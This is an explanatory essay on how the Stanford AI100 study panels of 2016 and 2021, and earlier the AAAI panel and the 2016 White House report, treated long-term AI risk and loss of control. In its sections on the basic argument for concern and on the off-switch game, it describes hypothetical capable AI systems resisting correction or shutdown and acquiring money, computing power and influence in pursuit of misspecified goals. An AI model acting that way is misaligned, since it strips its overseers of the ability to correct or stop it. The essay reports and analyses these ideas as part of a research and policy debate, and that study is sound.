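# How the Stanford AI100 study panels treated long-term AI risk in 2016 and 2021

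## What is AI100, and what was the dispute over long-term AI risk when it began?

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a programme at Stanford University that recruits a new group of experts every five years to assess artificial intelligence and its effects on society. It began in December 2014, and its founders intend it to run for at least a century. It has published three reports, in September 2016, September 2021 and November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) covered the latest report on 10 November.

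The first two AI100 reports differ in how they treat a contested subject, the chance that AI systems far more capable than those of the day might endanger humanity. The 2016 panel found no cause to worry about AI as an imminent threat to humankind. The 2021 panel put present harms first but gave some attention to the danger of people losing control of AI systems. The subject was already on AI100's agenda and in the newspapers before either panel met.

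### How the programme works

A Standing Committee with rotating members oversees AI100 over the long term. Every five years it recruits a Study Panel, which writes one report and then disbands. According to AI100, the committee draws on computer science, sociology, ethics, economics and other fields, and its current chair is Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, administers the programme.

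*Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), the founding memo by Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who proposed the study, set out the division of work between the Study Panels and the Standing Committee. A Study Panel works for about a year and ends with a report and a public presentation. The Standing Committee then brings the findings to people and organisations that might use them, and Stanford keeps a public archive of reports and deliberations.

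The committee also influences what a panel writes about, because Horvitz allowed it to give each panel terms of reference. Stanford HAI reports that the 2016 charge centred on city life, while the 2021 panel received fourteen written questions. For 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) lists twelve standing questions, which each panel answers anew, and two "deep dives". A panel's silence on a subject may therefore reflect its instructions as much as its opinion, which matters a good deal when reading the first report.

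### The terms, and the basic argument for concern

*Long-term AI risk* means harm expected from AI systems much more capable than those in use when a report was written. The phrase refers to how capable the systems are, not when they will arrive, though many people who used it in 2014 also thought such systems were decades away. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which is roughly how the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2002. *Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task.

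*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. A trading program that nobody manages to halt for half an hour would be a small case, and only a very large case would be existential.

The basic argument for concern is that a capable machine could do harm by pursuing a goal that leaves out something important, even if the machine is neither malicious nor conscious. Suppose engineers build a system that plans well, acts in the world and outdoes people at most intellectual work. They have to give it a goal, or train one into it, and goals tend to leave things out. A system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list can do so by speeding up treatment, but also by making it harder for patients to get onto the list. In a weak system the omission is a nuisance, because somebody notices and changes the instruction.

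A strong system can find many more of the unintended routes to its goal. It may also have a reason to resist correction, because its current goal will usually go unmet if people switch it off or rewrite that goal. Money, computing power and influence help with nearly any goal, so it may have a reason to acquire them too. If such a system plans better than its makers, they may fail to stop it, and if it has enough influence in the world, the damage may be permanent.

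Much of the debate over long-term AI risk is decades old. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure of the purpose they gave a machine if they could not easily interrupt it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, in which a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and so on. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later popularised the word *singularity* for the upheaval he expected to follow.

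Critics can reject the argument at several points. Machines of the required ability may be very far off, or may arrive so gradually that engineers catch each fault while it is still small. Software built for one application may never pursue an open-ended goal. And people who learn to build a system that understands the world that well may also learn, through the same work, how to make it understand what people want. Those who worry answer that gradual correction helps only when faults appear early, and that a system can understand what people want without acting on it. In 2014 no system came close to the abilities in question. Neither side could point to a decisive experiment, and much of the dispute depended on how fast each side expected the field to advance.

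### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Horvitz had already put these questions to a group of colleagues. In 2008, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), he commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists twenty-five members, including the chairs. Their task included responding to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences", and the description of the task cites Good and Vinge.

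The members divided into three groups. One examined the pace of AI and fears about control, another nearer-term challenges, and the third ethics and law. After months of e-mail and telephone calls, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had debated the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975. The choice of site was a deliberate reference to that meeting, but the chairs did not want the comparison taken too far. The biologists had met under a moratorium and in urgent circumstances. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", as Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*.

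That interim report, dated August 2009, records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group on control also suggested that scientists tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and turn attention back to challenges that people could act on sooner. Yet the panellists also felt that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some of them wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" that distinguished its different kinds, so that technical work could help assess likelihood and danger.

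The panel was more specific about nearer-term matters. Its members foresaw malicious software that would learn about individuals over long periods and then secretly act against them. No such crime had yet come to light, but they called for research on defenses. They also discussed privacy, how people and machines hand control back and forth, who should be liable when an autonomous system does serious harm, and machines that appear to care about someone but feel nothing.

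The document is weak evidence of expert opinion. Horvitz and Selman reported no vote and no probabilities. They advised scientists to explain why they were comfortable, but the report does not give those reasons. The closest it comes is the remark about progress, together with the admission that researchers found its pace somewhat disappointing. Those points bear on whether a dangerous system was close in 2009, but hardly at all on whether people could control one if it came.

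The word "overall" also reflected some disagreement. David McAllester, who chaired the group on control and led the discussion of the radical scenario, was more open to that scenario than the summary suggests. According to *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, he discussed the singularity with a colleague that summer and would not commit to a date, but thought it could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually.

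Press coverage had a different tone. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) opened with a robot that can find its own electrical outlets, computer viruses that no one can stop, and Predator drones. The Computational Complexity blogger thought the article read a little like bad science fiction. Horvitz and Selman, the panel chairs, republished their text in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, still as an *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012). No final report had appeared by then.

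### From the panel to a century-long study

Horvitz concluded that a single study could not deal with the questions the panel had raised. He wanted a series of studies long enough to build up an archive, and he chose a university as the most stable host. He proposed this to colleagues at Stanford early in 2014, and the university accepted that June. AI100 slides from 2015 quote Stanford's president, John Hennessy, who considered the university "obliged and qualified" to host the conversation because of its pioneering role in AI.

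Four of the seven members of the Standing Committee that oversaw the first report had been on the AAAI panel: Horvitz, Alan Mackworth, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz, the Harvard computer scientist who chaired the committee. McIlraith had also been on the panel, as had Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, who went on to chair the first Study Panel. AI100 therefore grew out of a group that had examined the radical scenarios together and had, on the whole, come away unconvinced, though this doesn't settle what the later panels would think.

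The framing memo lists eighteen topics, which Horvitz called a sampling. The first three are technical trends and surprises, the main opportunities, and delays in putting useful AI to work. The next nine are privacy, democracy, law, ethics, economics, warfare, crime, collaboration between people and machines, and the support of human thinking. Safety and autonomy is thirteenth, and "Loss of control of AI systems" is fourteenth. The last four are the psychology of living with smart machines, communication with the public, neuroscience, and the philosophy of mind.

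Under the fourteenth heading, Horvitz wrote that some people speculate that superintelligences might not act in accordance with human wishes and might threaten humanity, whether through slow refinement or a rapid climb to a singularity. He asked future panels whether such outcomes are possible, how they might come about, and what people could do beforehand to make them less likely. He also asked what research would help with a dangerous superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. He thought study could help either by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by guiding efforts to prevent them.

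The topic just before it, safety and autonomy, covers the technical questions of how to specify and verify safe behaviour, and whether a system could detect when it lacks the knowledge to act and ask people for help. Horvitz noted that progress on these questions would also be relevant to loss of control.

Horvitz also raised questions about people's fears of AI. Under psychology, he asked what lies behind fears of superintelligence and how popular stories feed them. Under communication, he asked whether anxiety about machines taking control, which "some consider premature or erroneous", might slow or shut down valuable research. He thought such anxieties should be addressed even if they were unwarranted. He was therefore concerned about both loss of control and overreaction to that possibility. Overall, he expected that delays and missed opportunities would "likely continue to outweigh"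 the concerns some people had voiced about AI.

Long-term risk was therefore on AI100's agenda from the start, raised as an open question by Horvitz, a founder who leaned toward optimism. The memo listed eighteen topics for a hundred-year study and did not require any one panel to take up long-term risk, so panels could postpone it. Horvitz has continued to consider both the short and the long term. In *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), he, Vincent Conitzer, McIlraith and Stone regretted the growing divide between the short-term and long-term camps and called both kinds of implication critical.

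### The public dispute of 2014–15

Stanford had accepted the proposal just before long-term AI risk became a public dispute. In July 2014 Bostrom, then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book-length version of the argument above. He argued that the first superintelligent system might gain a decisive advantage, and that its makers would have to solve the problem of control before they built it. In October Elon Musk said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and in December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Bill Gates also expressed concern in a Reddit interview in January 2015, saying "I don't understand why some people are not concerned" (quoted in Markoff, 2015, *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*).

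That same January the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter on robust and beneficial AI. In mild language, the signatories praised AI's potential benefits and asked for research to make sure that AI systems do what people want. Hawking and Musk signed, as did many AI researchers, including Horvitz and Selman. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark cited AI100's inclusion of loss of control as a precedent in an accompanying paper on research priorities. Signing the letter did not commit anyone to Bostrom's conclusions, so the long list of names is better evidence of support for safety research than of alarm.

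Other researchers thought the alarm was misplaced. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI emerging in the next few hundred years. He thought people were mistaking progress on narrow tasks for progress towards a mind with intentions. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu and earlier a member of the AAAI panel, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

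The two camps often argued past each other. Markoff described the alarm as a fear of self-aware machines out to harm the human race, and Brooks also argued against fears of malevolent AI, but Bostrom's concern was that a machine would competently pursue a badly chosen goal. The camps did disagree directly about timing. Brooks believed the necessary abilities were centuries away, in which case work on control could wait and might well be useless if done too early. Bostrom gave no firm date, but thought the problem was hard enough to justify starting before anyone knew how much time was left.

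In October 2016 the White House took a position between the two sides in a report on AI policy, which MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes at length. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the control problem. The White House officials wrote that prudence called for some attention to harmful superintelligence, but that such concerns "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI". They held that the best way to prepare for the speculative risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on longer-term capabilities.

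Grosz and Stone (2018) recall in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that AI100's organisers had expected to spend several years choosing a theme and recruiting a panel. But within a few months of the launch, they saw that AI was entering daily life and drawing intense public scrutiny too quickly to wait that long. The Standing Committee shortened the schedule, and by February 2016, fourteen months after the launch, the first Study Panel was drafting its report.

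## What did the 2016 report say about AI as a threat to humankind?

Peter Stone and the sixteen other members of the first Study Panel published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) on 1 September 2016. The 52-page report looks about fifteen years ahead at life in a typical North American city, the setting the Standing Committee had asked for. It covers eight areas: transport, home robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety, work and entertainment. No chapter deals with danger to humankind, and the panel's remarks on that danger and on people's fear of AI total about 300 words in seven places.

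| Page | Part of the report | Length | The panel's point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Executive summary | 50 words | There is no cause for concern about an imminent threat. Machines with self-sustaining long-term goals do not exist and are unlikely in the near future. |
| 5 | Executive summary | 63 words | Fear and suspicion would slow AI or drive it underground, and so hold up work on safety. |
| 6 | Overview, opening lines | 57 words | Frightening portrayals of AI are fiction. Superhuman robots are not on the horizon and are probably impossible. |
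| 10 | Overview, policy | 21 words | Near-term systems are unlikely to choose to harm people. |
| 10 | Overview, policy | 27 words | Misunderstanding could turn people against useful technology. Inappropriate regulation would be a tragic mistake. |
| 39 | Work | 63 words | AI is highly unlikely to replace all human jobs within a generation, as some people fear. |
| 48 | Policy guidelines | 29 words | Scare-mongering could feed opposition to AI, which would be a tragic mistake. |

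Grosz and Stone describe the report as having three levels: an executive summary, a five-page overview that summarises the core, and the core itself. Statements about a threat to humankind appear only in the executive summary and the overview, not in the core. None of the report's 161 footnotes is attached to these statements. The report does not contain the words "superintelligence", "singularity" or "existential", or Bostrom's name.

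The panellists met in July 2016 to choose their main messages, which they printed in the margins. These messages include the warning that misunderstandings could fuel opposition to AI, but not the finding about an imminent threat, which journalists later quoted more than anything else in the coverage described below.

### Four claims and their support

The 2016 panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" (p. 4), and contrasted this with "the more fantastic predictions for AI in the popular press". It added that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and that nobody was likely to in the near future.

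The panel had a fair amount of indirect evidence for its claim that no threat was imminent. The AI systems of 2016 were specialised, each application took years of research and careful construction, and the panel knew of no "general purpose" AI. The chapter on home robots shows how far from general the technology was. The Roomba vacuum cleaner had sold in the millions since 2002, yet such robots still worked only on flat floors, and the many other household uses people once expected had not appeared. The panel also expected AI to advance gradually, "not in sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves", which would make it easier for people to adapt.

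That argument is good for the next few years but weaker for the fifteen years the panel was considering. In 2004, no team finished a desert race for driverless cars run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The panel itself remarked that few people then predicted that mainstream companies would be developing and deploying autonomous cars by 2015. It also conceded that small improvements in technique, computing power or data can occasionally lead to game-changing applications. After such a recent surprise, the panel should have indicated how wrong its forecast to 2030 might be, but it did not. It also did not define "imminent", though the surrounding sentences suggest a date before 2030.

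The claim about long-term goals is partly an observation that hardly anyone in the dispute would have contested and partly a forecast that the panel didn't separately argue for. How much the claim bears on the danger depends on what the panel meant by "intent". If it meant that a machine keeps pursuing a distant goal and plans around obstacles, it had identified a real premise of Bostrom's argument, because a system without lasting goals has little reason to stop people from switching it off. But the panel may simply have meant a wish to do harm. The remark on page 10 that near-term systems are unlikely to "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people" suggests this second meaning, which doesn't cover a system that hurts people while doing exactly what its makers told it to do.

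The opening of the overview goes much further: "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". This is the only place where Stone and colleagues judged what machines could ever become, and they gave no reason for it. It also fits badly with their definition of intelligence six pages later, which placed a pocket calculator and a human brain on one spectrum, differing in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality" but not in kind. They thought that many systems already exceeded human intelligence, at least in speed, and expected the sensing algorithms in cars to outperform people soon. Their account of intelligence doesn't imply a barrier somewhere above human level, though one may exist.

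The remark about a "race" of robots is easier to defend if taken literally, because robots need bodies and the panel thought reliable hardware was difficult and expensive to build. But taken that way, the sentence is about films and has little bearing on software, which was what Bostrom and Russell were worried about.

The last of the four claims is that fear of AI itself does harm. If people approach AI mainly with suspicion, the panel wrote, they will make mistakes that slow the technology or push it underground, and this will impede work on making it safe. This is plausible, and Horvitz had raised a similar worry in the founding memo. The closest thing to evidence comes at the end of the report, in a comparison of privacy regulation in five countries by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who was a member of the Standing Committee. They found that strict, detailed rules in Spain and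 France led companies to focus on avoiding fines, while broader mandates in Germany and the United States, combined with transparency and real enforcement, led companies to take responsibility for privacy themselves.

That is evidence about how to design regulation. It doesn't show that public fear drives research underground or reduces work on safety. In January 2015, public concern was accompanied by an open letter asking for more safety research, so fear could also increase work on safety, a possibility the panel didn't consider.

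### The dangers the panel took seriously

The panel said much more about harms from specialised systems. In the near term, it expected AI to replace tasks more often than whole jobs, and to create some new jobs, but its long-run outlook was rather grim. It warned that as labour becomes less important to production, a majority of citizens may find that their work no longer pays for "a socially acceptable standard of living". Without new policies, the gains may go to a small group at the top. The panel mentioned a guaranteed basic income and thought that everyone should be entitled to a share of the wealth AI produces.

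On bias, the panel worried that predictive policing would lead the police to target innocent people. A program can discriminate by race even if it has no data on race, because postcodes and other innocent-looking data correlate with it. Some speech recognition already worked poorly for women and for people with accents. But the panel thought that well-designed systems might make less biased decisions than people about matters such as loans and prison sentences, partly because auditors can inspect a program more easily than a person.

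The panel's privacy concerns ranged from surveillance cameras and drones to machines that seem human. The report cited an experiment in which people were more willing to tell a computer when they were born if the computer first told them when it was built. The panel could also imagine media conglomerates becoming "Big Brothers" that control which ideas and online experiences reach particular people.

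The report comes closest to the problem of control in its passages on the safety of deployed systems. Some cars in 2016 drove themselves but relied on a person to take over when something went wrong. The panel doubted that this arrangement could last, because people who trust the car pay less attention and so are least reliable when they are most needed. The first death in a crash involving such a car had drawn attention to the problem that summer. The panel also noted that robots learning by trial and error need ways to explore without hurting anyone. It foresaw legal problems when a system behaves in a way its designers did not expect. American courts generally award compensation only for foreseeable injuries, so a blameless victim might receive nothing.

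These are small cases of the control problem that worried Bostrom. The panel did not ask whether the problem gets harder as machines become more capable. It also left out military uses because the report focused on cities, but it stressed that AI in warfare could be destabilising and needed careful monitoring.

The panel agreed that attempts to regulate "AI" in general "would be misguided" because AI has no clear definition and the risks differ greatly from one domain to another. It preferred the existing American approach, in which the Food and Drug Administration oversees medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration oversees drones, and so on. It recommended that governments at every level acquire technical expertise in AI, that they remove obstacles to research on fairness, security, privacy and social impact, and that public and private funders spend more on interdisciplinary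 studies of AI's effects on society. The obstacles to research included computer-crime and copyright laws that might deter outsiders from taking a company's system apart to test it.

The panel wanted tough transparency requirements and meaningful enforcement, and it accepted that various industries would need their own rules. But regulation by sector works for AI only while each system belongs to a particular sector. A system that could do legal work, medical diagnosis and programming equally well would have no obvious regulator. The panel's advice on regulation therefore depended on its forecast that AI would remain specialised.

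### Whether "dismissal" is a fair word

The panel's defenders can point out that it limited its claims with the words "imminent", "near future" and "near-term", and that it was considering a period that ended in 2030. The panel also acknowledged that nobody can foresee future AI "with perfect clarity", and wanted governments to keep re-evaluating their policies as evidence came in. Another panel would reassess the subject in five years. Bostrom had given no firm date for superintelligence, so he could have accepted the finding on page 4 without giving up any of his argument.

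That compatibility is also the main reason to find the passage unsatisfactory. The dispute of 2014–15 was also about whether AI would eventually be dangerous and whether to start work early, and the statement that no threat is imminent settles neither question. Someone who believes the danger is real but forty years away can fully agree with that statement and still want a research programme now.

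The panel treated another distant problem, the loss of jobs, differently. It thought the sudden loss of all human jobs highly unlikely, but it still considered a time, beyond the period it was studying, when most people's labour might be worth too little to live on. It concluded that it was "not too soon for social debate". The panel could likewise have called the danger from advanced machines remote and still recommended some early work on controlling them.

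The omission was at least partly deliberate. In 2018, Grosz and Stone explained that the authors had given little weight to positions they considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, because they wanted a balanced and sober account from people at the centre of the field. Grosz and Stone did not explain how the panel decided which positions were excessive. They also wrote that a "general purpose AI" capability, which engineers could build into any device to make it more intelligent, "remains science fiction".

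It is therefore unfair to call the finding on page 4 a dismissal, since it is a defensible forecast about the near future. The word does fit the sentence on page 6, where the panel went beyond timing and gave no argument, and it fits the report's general treatment of the subject. The panel associated the danger with films, novels, the popular press and scare-mongering, and never mentioned that some AI researchers took it seriously. A reader new to the subject would not have learned from the report that the argument for concern doesn't depend on a malevolent robot.

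### How the press and critics received it

Journalists covered the report widely, and many led with its reassurance. ScienceAlert reported that experts had found "no evidence" of an imminent threat and that AI could not plot world domination, "for now, at least". "No evidence" was stronger than the panel's phrase, "no cause for concern". Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us* repeated the finding in slightly altered words taken from another outlet. Both articles kept the time limit in some form. The idea of robots that want to kill people went further than the panel's wording, but the panel had encouraged it by contrasting its findings with film plots.

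According to a Georgia Tech notice (2016), the roboticist Ron Arkin celebrated the report for dispelling many of the doomsday prophecies of popular culture. The MIT Technology Review article linked in the notice, *AI Wants to Be Your Bro, Not Your Foe* (2016), also carried two critical responses. Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, agreed with the panel about the opportunities but thought it might have dismissed the risks from unforeseen technological shifts too hastily. He said the claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible was controversial, and that some AI researchers considered it "too pessimistic" about what the field could achieve.

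Russell, who was launching a research centre on human-compatible AI at Berkeley that week, agreed that AI was not an imminent threat, though he questioned whether the report was too optimistic. His agreement supports the narrow reading of page 4, because he was one of the best-known advocates of work on controlling AI. Tegmark objected mainly to page 6. The debate then moved to what AI researchers in general believed, after the panel member Oren Etzioni published a poll and Russell and Allan Dafoe replied to it.

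### The White House report of October 2016

Six weeks after the panel published its report, on 12 October, the White House released its own, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, it followed a series of public workshops and a request for public comments. Grosz and Stone believe that the AI100 report helped shape both the workshops and the White House documents. The workshop on safety and control took place in June, before the AI100 report was published, so the published report cannot have shaped it, but the panellists or their drafts may have influenced it.

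The officials were as sceptical about timing as the panel. In the passages that MIRI reproduces, they described a "broad chasm" between the specialised AI that existed then and General AI, which they defined as a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. They agreed with what they took to be the consensus of private-sector experts that General AI was at least decades away. They concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

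But they first explained the concerns, including an intelligence explosion after which people at best lose control of their destiny and at worst die out. They contrasted this with many researchers' hope for intelligent helpers and teammates that operate safely. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Google researchers and others on technical ways AI systems can go wrong.

They also gave a reason for concentrating on existing problems while funding longer-term research. They argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near and medium term whether or not the fears are justified. If that is right, officials don't need to settle the dispute about superintelligence before they act.

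The argument works only to the extent that present and future safety problems overlap, and the public comments that the White House received contain evidence on both sides. Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four research topics, including how to make sure that an algorithm does not resist interruption and how to supervise a system when feedback is rare. Researchers could start on all four with 2016 software, which suggests a large overlap. Andrew Critch of MIRI wrote that machine learning researchers often build something and see what happens, and that nobody should develop a superintelligent machine that way. He wanted a theory that people could use to reason about such a machine before they switched it on, even for testing. Fixing the faults in current products might never produce such a theory, which suggests that the overlap is limited.

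The officials also considered how the government would notice that General AI was approaching. They suggested prediction markets and repeated surveys of experts, and they asked researchers which milestones to watch for. Some researchers proposed a robot that could do the full range of housework as well as a person. Others proposed a single method that could do the work of several, or a solution to a specific technical problem such as transferring what a system has learned to a new task. President Obama likewise told Wired that it was prudent to look for signs of general intelligence. He expected that people who saw it coming "over the course of three decades, five decades" would be able to deal with it, though that depends on the signs appearing early enough.

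The AI100 panel proposed no milestones of this kind and no research on controlling more advanced systems. It could have proposed both and still been sceptical about superintelligence. In its submission to the White House, the AAAI said that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence, and complained of false perceptions of threat. But it also called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and for the government to consider limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions where people could no longer oversee them.

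The 2016 Stanford report did not push for broad regulation of AI, and Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) noted that the White House was not pushing for it either. White House officials did ask practitioners to ensure that AI systems are "governable" and stay consistent with human values, in a passage that the privacy group EPIC quoted in *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

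The White House officials' more careful treatment of the long term made little difference to some headlines. Stephanie Mlot's 2016 article for PCMag was titled "White House: We're researching AI, but don't worry about killer robots". Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the officials had still underestimated what AI would do to society, and that their recommendations on transparency were weak as a result.

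## What did the 2021 report say, and how did it differ?

The second Study Panel published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* on 16 September 2021. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the seventeen-member panel. Its members answered fourteen questions written by the Standing Committee (Brown University, 2021). The tenth was "What are the most pressing dangers of AI?"

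The panel's answer to that question is about three pages long, or some 1,650 words without notes and captions. Two sentences are about people losing control of AI systems. Almost all the rest is about harm that existing technology was already doing or could easily do.

### The dangers the panel named

The opening paragraph briefly lists several dangers. The panel wrote that as AI has spread, so have misuse, overuse and deliberate abuse. The two sentences on control come next, followed by one on a "particularly visible danger", that AI makes it easier to build machines that can spy and kill on a large scale. The panel then discussed four dangers that it considered subtler but important "at present", each under its own heading. AI100 also put this discussion online as *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021).

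*Techno-solutionism*, the belief that AI is a cure-all, comes first, with about 240 words. It tempts officials and managers to automate decisions that software handles badly. An automated system for social services may turn away migrants and other people whose circumstances don't fit its rules. Amazon dropped a recruiting tool in 2018 because it had learned from old hiring data to rate women lower. The panel also described feedback loops, in which a recommendation system learns from biased users and then strengthens their bias. Its example, Google's PageRank, is a poor one because it scores pages by the links between them, not by what users click.

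Panel member Toby Walsh gave a new example that week in Axios' *When AI breaks bad* (2021). Two large Australian states were about to let police try facial recognition to check that people in COVID-19 quarantine were staying home. Walsh complained that this had happened without any debate, despite the technology's known, serious risks of bias.

The longest part, about 630 words, is about the danger of a *statistical perspective on justice*. The panel feared that courts and the public would treat a computed probability as a fact. In a 2016 case study of an American city, Kristian Lum and William Isaac found that software for predicting crime disproportionately flagged areas with more poor and non-white residents. Other programs estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Judges increasingly rely on them in sentencing, though even the designers warned against reading the estimates as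 near certainties. Programs could show a confidence level with each prediction, but the panel saw no guarantee that people would use that information sensibly.

This part also covers hiring and credit. Auditors of one résumé-screening tool found that it associated good job performance most strongly with being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. Among Europeans, loan risk correlates with whether a person uses a Mac or a PC, which is a proxy for wealth. People who suspect such a tool has wronged them may not be able to find out enough to sue, and American courts have decided few cases that would help them.

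*Disinformation* gets only about 130 words, though the panel thought AI could become "a threat to democracy and a tool for fascism". Criminals, rogue states, extremists and ordinary interest groups can use deepfakes (realistic fake videos) and automated accounts to mislead people and fake consensus. Arguments about what is real then turn into arguments about who gets to decide, and the panel thought these often end in favour of entrenched interests.

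The last danger, *discrimination in medicine*, gets about 530 words. Companies tend to sell one system to many hospitals, where it may fail simply because doctors order tests differently. Staff may then swing between ignoring the system and trusting it even when it is wrong. A program for spotting melanoma did better than doctors in one study, but its makers had trained it mostly on light-skinned people. Black Americans with melanoma already have a five-year survival rate 17 percentage points below that of white Americans.

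The panel did not rank these dangers by severity, and word counts are a poor guide to how it would have ranked them. The threat to democracy gets about a quarter as many words as bias in medicine, but the panel is very unlikely to have thought it only a quarter as serious. The short passage on control is therefore weak evidence that the panel considered the matter minor.

### The two sentences on control

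The panel wrote that as AI systems become more capable and more fully built into society's infrastructure, "the implications of losing meaningful control over them become more concerning". It added that new research aims to rethink the field's foundations so that AI systems depend less on "explicit, and easily misspecified, objectives". These two sentences total 51 words, about 3 per cent of the answer.

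The first of them combines two reasons for concern. One is capability, as in Bostrom's argument, where a system outwits the people who want to correct it. The other is dependence. If a country runs its hospitals and payments on software that nobody can switch off without causing chaos, people have lost a good deal of control even if the software is simple. The panel did not say which reason it meant, or whether it meant both.

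The panel also wrote about the implications of losing control, not its likelihood. It claimed only that the consequences would get worse as AI became stronger and more widespread, so a reader could accept the sentence and still think a serious loss of control very unlikely.

It cited *The Alignment Problem* (2020), Brian Christian's book for general readers about bias in current systems and the control of future ones, and a 2020 progress report from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The 2016 panel had not mentioned work of this kind, so the citations are a real change, though neither source measures the danger.

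The panel didn't explain the research. An objective is misspecified when it differs from what people want in a way that matters. Russell proposes building systems that are unsure what people want and have to learn it from what people do. His group used a simple model, the off-switch game, to show why such a system might accept correction.

Suppose a system thinks an action is equally likely to gain its user 10 points or lose them 12. Acting without asking would lose 1 point on average, and doing nothing would score 0. If the system instead proposes the action and lets the user stop it, a sensible user will allow it only in the good case, which raises the average to 5. The system therefore does better by leaving the off switch in the user's hands. This incentive disappears if the system becomes certain of what the user wants, and it weakens if the user often makes mistakes, so this approach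 is only a starting point.

The panel's answer included a good example of a misspecified objective, but discussed it under medical discrimination. Many American hospitals used an algorithm from the company Optum to decide which patients might benefit from extra care. Its designers made sure that it did not consider race, but they used how much a patient would cost the health system in future as a measure of how ill the patient was. Care for Black patients costs on average $1,800 a year less than care for other patients with the same medical needs, so the algorithm underestimated how much help Black patients needed.

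Optum's algorithm did what its designers asked, but they had chosen the wrong measure. Once people noticed the fault, nothing in the software prevented them from using a better one. Researchers who worry about loss of control ask what happens when the fault is harder to notice or the system has a reason to resist the change. A sentence or two on Optum would have connected the present harms the panel discussed to that question.

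Many readers probably missed the passage, because the summary of answers that opens the 2021 report leaves it out. The summary of the tenth answer begins with the same sentence about misuse, then moves to techno-solutionism without mentioning control. The 2016 panel's reassurance was easier to find because the panel had put its statements at the front of its report.

### Values and general AI

The panel came closer to long-term risk in its answer to the third question, on the most inspiring open problems in AI. It wrote that perhaps the most inspiring is to build machines that work smoothly with people and make decisions in line with "fluid and complex human values and preferences".

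It warned that researchers who concentrate on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, can move away from that goal. It cited the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that if an employer rewards only the easily measured part of a job, workers will neglect the rest and overall performance may get worse. This is much the same problem as a misspecified objective. The AI100 panel used the result to explain how bias got into machine-learning systems. Researchers had pursued accuracy on the data they had and paid little attention to whom the data represented.

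The panel also thought it naive to suppose engineers could build a core set of universal values directly into AI systems. Even "do not kill" varies between societies, since some states execute criminals. Road planners also accept some deaths in exchange for faster traffic. The panel wanted AI systems that can learn local norms and adapt when these change. It also wanted independent third parties to be able to review why a system acted as it did.

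These hard problems are mostly about whose values a machine should follow. The control problem would remain even if everybody agreed on the values, because a system can correctly identify a norm and still not act on it. Independent review also depends on people still being able to enforce the reviewers' findings. The panel's ideas about accountability are useful as long as people have control, but they don't explain how people would keep it.

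The fifth question concerned the prospects for more general AI. The panel thought that fully general systems were still far off but saw progress in three areas. Systems could learn from raw text by predicting missing words, without people labeling the examples. They were also getting better at learning several tasks without forgetting earlier ones, and at adapting what they had learned to new situations. DeepMind's work on the game of Go showed how much progress was still needed, because its training method was general but the player it produced could only play Go.

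The 2021 panel thought that AI most lacked common sense, including an understanding of cause and effect and the ability to draw analogies. It said AI systems might never acquire common sense or general intelligence without being "more tightly coupled to the physical world". This is more careful than the 2016 panel's remark that superhuman robots are probably not even possible, because the 2021 panel named a specific obstacle that engineers might overcome, though it gave no date.

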